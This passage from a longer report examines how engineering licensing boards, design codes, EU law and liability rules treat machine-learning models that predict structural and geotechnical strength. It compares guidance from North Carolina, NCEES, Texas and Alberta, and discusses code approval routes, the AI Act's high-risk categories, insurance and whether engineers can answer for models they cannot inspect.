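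Comparing learned models with finite element software helps to choose between these readings. A second finite element program is a good check on the first because both solve the same equations and should agree, but a second learned model is a weaker check because it may share the first one's errors. This is a good reason to ask for more from learned models, and the rule makes most sense as a requirement for a check that does not depend on the model's training data. A few load tests would provide that check as well as a formula would.

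The guidelines give no worked example and do not define AI, so it is unclear whether they cover a regression with five coefficients. An engineer in North Carolina who wants to rely on a looser reading would be wise to ask the board first.

### Other boards

NCEES adopted a less demanding position in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reprints it for the state's licensees, with a letter explaining that it is not part of Idaho's law or rules. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) concluded that existing rules were adequate.

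| Body | What the engineer must do with an AI result | What this means for a learned strength model |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina board | Be able to reproduce it without AI | On a strict reading, it can only supplement a conventional calculation |
| NCEES | Check it independently, and document methods, data sources and assumptions | It could support a design if the training data are documented and another check agrees |
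| Texas board | Review it for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles | It could support a design, and the engineer chooses how to check it |
| APEGA, Alberta | Confirm that it is accurate and appropriate, as with software, calculators or lookup tables | The same, but an engineer who cannot judge the model's limits should not use it |

None of the four sets a numerical limit, such as a minimum number of tests or a maximum acceptable scatter. The Texas wording still imposes some constraint, because a model that predicts less ground movement under stronger shaking, as the unconstrained Christchurch models did, is inconsistent with accepted principles whatever its test score.

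Alberta's comparison with lookup tables is apt in one way, because a random forest returns stored averages much as a table does. But a manufacturer or code committee has normally checked a published design table, while a forest downloaded from a paper may have been checked only against a random split of its data.

In Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use" of AI and notes that members already use such tools. Building Enclosure reports that American architects' licensing boards insist that the licensed practitioner stay in responsible control, and that they plan to reassess what that control involves.

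Britain's newest rules on AI come from bodies outside structural engineering. The surveyors' institution RICS has a professional standard that took effect on 9 March 2026 and applies to all its members (Sensors and Systems, 2025, *RICS releases first global standard for responsible use of AI in surveying*). The building services engineers' body, CIBSE, issued a position statement in November on AI's opportunities, risks and safeguards (Traviss, 2026, *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*). For structural engineers, the closest British equivalent is IStructE's advice that a senior engineer review any design made with AI.

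### How codes admit a new method

Structural codes generally allow methods they do not contain, provided that someone shows the result is safe enough. In the Eurocodes, the way to show this by testing is the Annex D calibration described earlier, which derives a design resistance from a set of tests and a prediction model.

More generally, the 2002 text of EN 1990 allows an engineer to replace a Eurocode application rule with another rule after showing that the replacement agrees with the underlying principles and is at least equivalent in safety, serviceability and durability. Under a note to this clause, the engineer cannot claim that the resulting design complies wholly with EN 1990, which matters commercially because many contracts ask for full compliance.

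The American concrete code, ACI 318-19, lets the sponsor of a design system that the code does not cover present its data to the building official, or to a board of examiners that the official appoints. The sponsor must show by successful use, analysis or tests that the system is adequate. The examiners can investigate the data, require more tests and write rules for the system. Once the official approves and publishes these rules, they have the same force as the code. The International Building Code, on which most American states base their own codes, lets an official approve an alternative that is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes. Australia's National Construction Code accepts a "Performance Solution" supported by evidence such as tests, expert judgement or comparison with the standard rules.

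The stud model has no record of successful use, so its sponsor would have to support it with tests. The submission would include the test database, the model's errors on data from laboratories kept out of training, the safety factor, the range of studs covered and the exact version of the model. Few building departments employ anyone who could judge such a submission, so the building official would probably ask for an outside reviewer. ASCE 7, the American standard for structural loads, already requires independent peer review when an engineer uses its performance-based procedures.

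Independent checking is routine elsewhere for some structures. In Germany, state-recognised checking engineers review the calculations for larger buildings. For the most complex British highway structures, a separate organisation checks the design, and the highway authority must approve any departure from its standards. A checker who recalculates a stud with the Eurocode formula will get 75 kilonewtons where the designer has 100 from the model. The checker then has to judge the evidence behind the model, which takes different skills from finding arithmetic errors.

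Eurocode 7 also gives geotechnical engineers the observational method, which suits learned models well. The designer begins with a prediction, sets limits on acceptable movement, monitors the ground during construction and carries out a prepared plan if the movement exceeds the limits. A learned model of tunnelling settlement could be wrong and still do little harm, because the measurements would expose the error in time. The method does not help with liquefaction, because the prediction can't be checked against measurements until an earthquake happens.

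Each of these approvals usually covers a single project or jurisdiction. A code committee would have to adopt a model for general use, and no committee appears to have adopted or drafted design rules for learned models. The American Concrete Institute has a committee on machine learning, and its listed goals include guidelines to evaluate "potential code provisions for ML". Other committees have reported on research. Taffese, Hilloulin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in concrete durability*, reviewed work from 2013 to 2024 for the international materials body RILEM, and a Japan Concrete Institute committee collected databases and examples of predictive models.

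A design code could adopt a model without printing it. The 2022 edition of ASCE 7 sends engineers to an online US Geological Survey database for the earthquake shaking at a site. Those values come from a large computer model of faults and ground motion that no designer could reproduce by hand. Engineers accept them because specialists reviewed the model in public and the standard specifies which version applies. A committee could treat a machine learning model of beam strength the same way, by publishing one frozen version with its data and limits.

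### What EU law covers

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which normally don't include models that predict the strength of a beam or foundation. According to the European Commission, a system can qualify as high-risk through EU product law or the list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III.

The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. The Act's list of product laws does not include the Construction Products Regulation, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 without adding it. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the list where most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly. A learned model that controls a tunnel-boring machine would therefore come mainly under machinery law.

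Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, the organisation using the system must also be an officially designated "critical entity". Designing a bridge is not managing or operating road traffic, so a design model falls outside this category even if an error could make the bridge collapse.

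Some monitoring systems fall within Annex III. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classes a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk because it helps to prevent collapse. It does not class predictive maintenance as high-risk, because this is one precaution among several and the infrastructure can operate safely without it. By that reasoning, a machine-learning model that was the only safeguard against a bridge pier settling might be high-risk. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component by tying a safety function to the purpose the provider intends, and it excludes systems meant only for purposes such as user assistance or efficiency. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes a second test in the Commission's guidance, based on whether a failure would endanger people or property.

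The Annex III duties apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the Annex III date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining might count as a significant change, which would matter to an operator that updates its model every year. Since the Omnibus, any firm using AI, including a design office with a learned strength model, must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy.

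The European Union's new Construction Products Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/3110*, governs the sale of products such as cement, steel sections and precast beams. It covers physical items and leaves the regulation of construction works to member states, according to the European Parliament's *New Regulation on Construction Products*. A design model is neither a physical item nor part of the works, but the regulation could still matter to a manufacturer that wanted to declare a precast beam's strength from a model's prediction, because the assessment method for that product would have to allow this. Most of the requirements have applied since 8 January 2026 and the penalties follow on 8 January 2027, according to the compliance consultancy Conformance. Parts of the old regulation stay in force until 2040.

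National building rules therefore decide whether an engineer in the EU may design with a learned model, mostly through the code routes described above.

### Liability, insurance and firm policies

When a design causes loss, courts generally ask whether the engineer met the standard of care, which is the skill and care a competent engineer would have used in the same circumstances. Following a recognised code is good evidence of care, though not a complete defence. An engineer who relied on a learned model would have less evidence of care, because so few other engineers use one.

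The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) reports interviews with 21 people, including people from engineering firms, public clients and insurers, as well as lawyers and licensing officials, in the United States. The legal and insurance interviewees said that liability comes from failing to review AI results with reasonable care, not from AI itself. Some expected that claimants would in future also ask why an engineer had not used an AI check. The institute chose its interviewees for their experience and warns that their views do not represent the profession as a whole. The interviews also concerned AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about strength models.

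Public clients in the study cared little about which tools a firm used. One said, "I care whether the answer is right." But some infrastructure owners have begun to add contract clauses on AI that cover matters such as disclosure, approval and confidentiality. A disclosure clause would override the conclusion in case 24-2 that an engineer need not tell the client about using AI.

The institute advises firms to review their insurance cover as their use of AI grows. Engineers' professional liability policies usually cover negligence but exclude guarantees, so an engineer who promised that a learned model would be accurate to within 10% might have no cover for the promise. These policies also usually cover only claims made while they are in force, whatever the date of the design. A flaw in a strength model could stay hidden until an earthquake decades later, when the firm may no longer have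 a policy.

The deadline for suing may also have passed by then. California, for example, bars most claims for property damage from hidden construction defects ten years after the project is substantially complete. A building may stand for 50 years or more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a designer little incentive to worry about errors that only a rare load would reveal.

NCSEA found that some firms ban AI, some strongly encourage it and others have no policy. It offers a sample policy that firms can adapt. The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) has also published AI guidelines for design firms, but states that the guidelines do not establish any part of the standard of care. ACEC has a clear interest in saying this, because a claimant could otherwise use the guidelines against its members.

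Advice conflicts on what records firms should keep. The ACEC Research Institute's interviewees generally wanted firms to document the engineer's judgement and saw no need to log every use of AI. The North Carolina board asks for comprehensive records of inputs, processing methods, tool assessments and validation. The fuller record is easy to keep for a machine-learning model that predicts strength, because each prediction has few inputs. It would also let a firm find the affected projects if the model proved faulty.

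### Can one engineer answer for a model nobody can inspect?

ASCE, the licensing boards and most of the institute's interviewees say the engineer remains responsible. This gives the public one identifiable person who can refuse to use a tool and who could lose their licence, and it prevents designers from blaming software for bad decisions. Engineers have long relied on things they cannot fully inspect, including finite element programs and the chemistry of the steel they specify.

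Mills test their steel to a product standard and code committees examine formulas for years, but the engineer may be the only check on a downloaded machine learning model. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), executive director of Florida's engineering board, writes that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work. Raybon also asks whether an engineer can truly review and approve something an algorithm produced.

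Engineers are often unlikely to discover from experience that a model's design values are too high. Suppose a model was calibrated so that 1 member in 850 would be weaker than its design value, but the true figure for new cases is 1 in 20. An engineer who load-tested members to destruction would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one that fell short. Practising engineers do not run such tests, and ordinary service loads would not reveal the problem, so only someone with the training data and validation results could find it.

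Holding the engineer responsible can still work, because an engineer who cannot examine the evidence for a model can decline to rely on it. In its guidance, APEGA tells licensees not to use AI tools whose risks and limits they are not competent to understand. But a firm under price pressure may accept a tool that its competitors already use, and the engineer who seals the drawings may have little say.

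NSPE's proposal would keep the designer responsible and add a second responsible person. American practice has a precedent in delegated design, where a manufacturer's engineer designs and seals the roof trusses or steel connections, and the building's engineer sets the requirements and reviews the result. By analogy, a licensed engineer working for the model's developer could seal a report on the model's data, validation and limits. That engineer would be responsible for whether the limits were right, and the designer would be responsible for using the model within them.

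European law is moving towards making developers liable as well. New product liability rules, which cover products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Someone injured because of a defective model could claim against the company that supplied it. The rules exempt free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity, which probably describes most of the machine learning models researchers have published. The engineer who uses one of those models would remain the only person likely to be held responsible for it.
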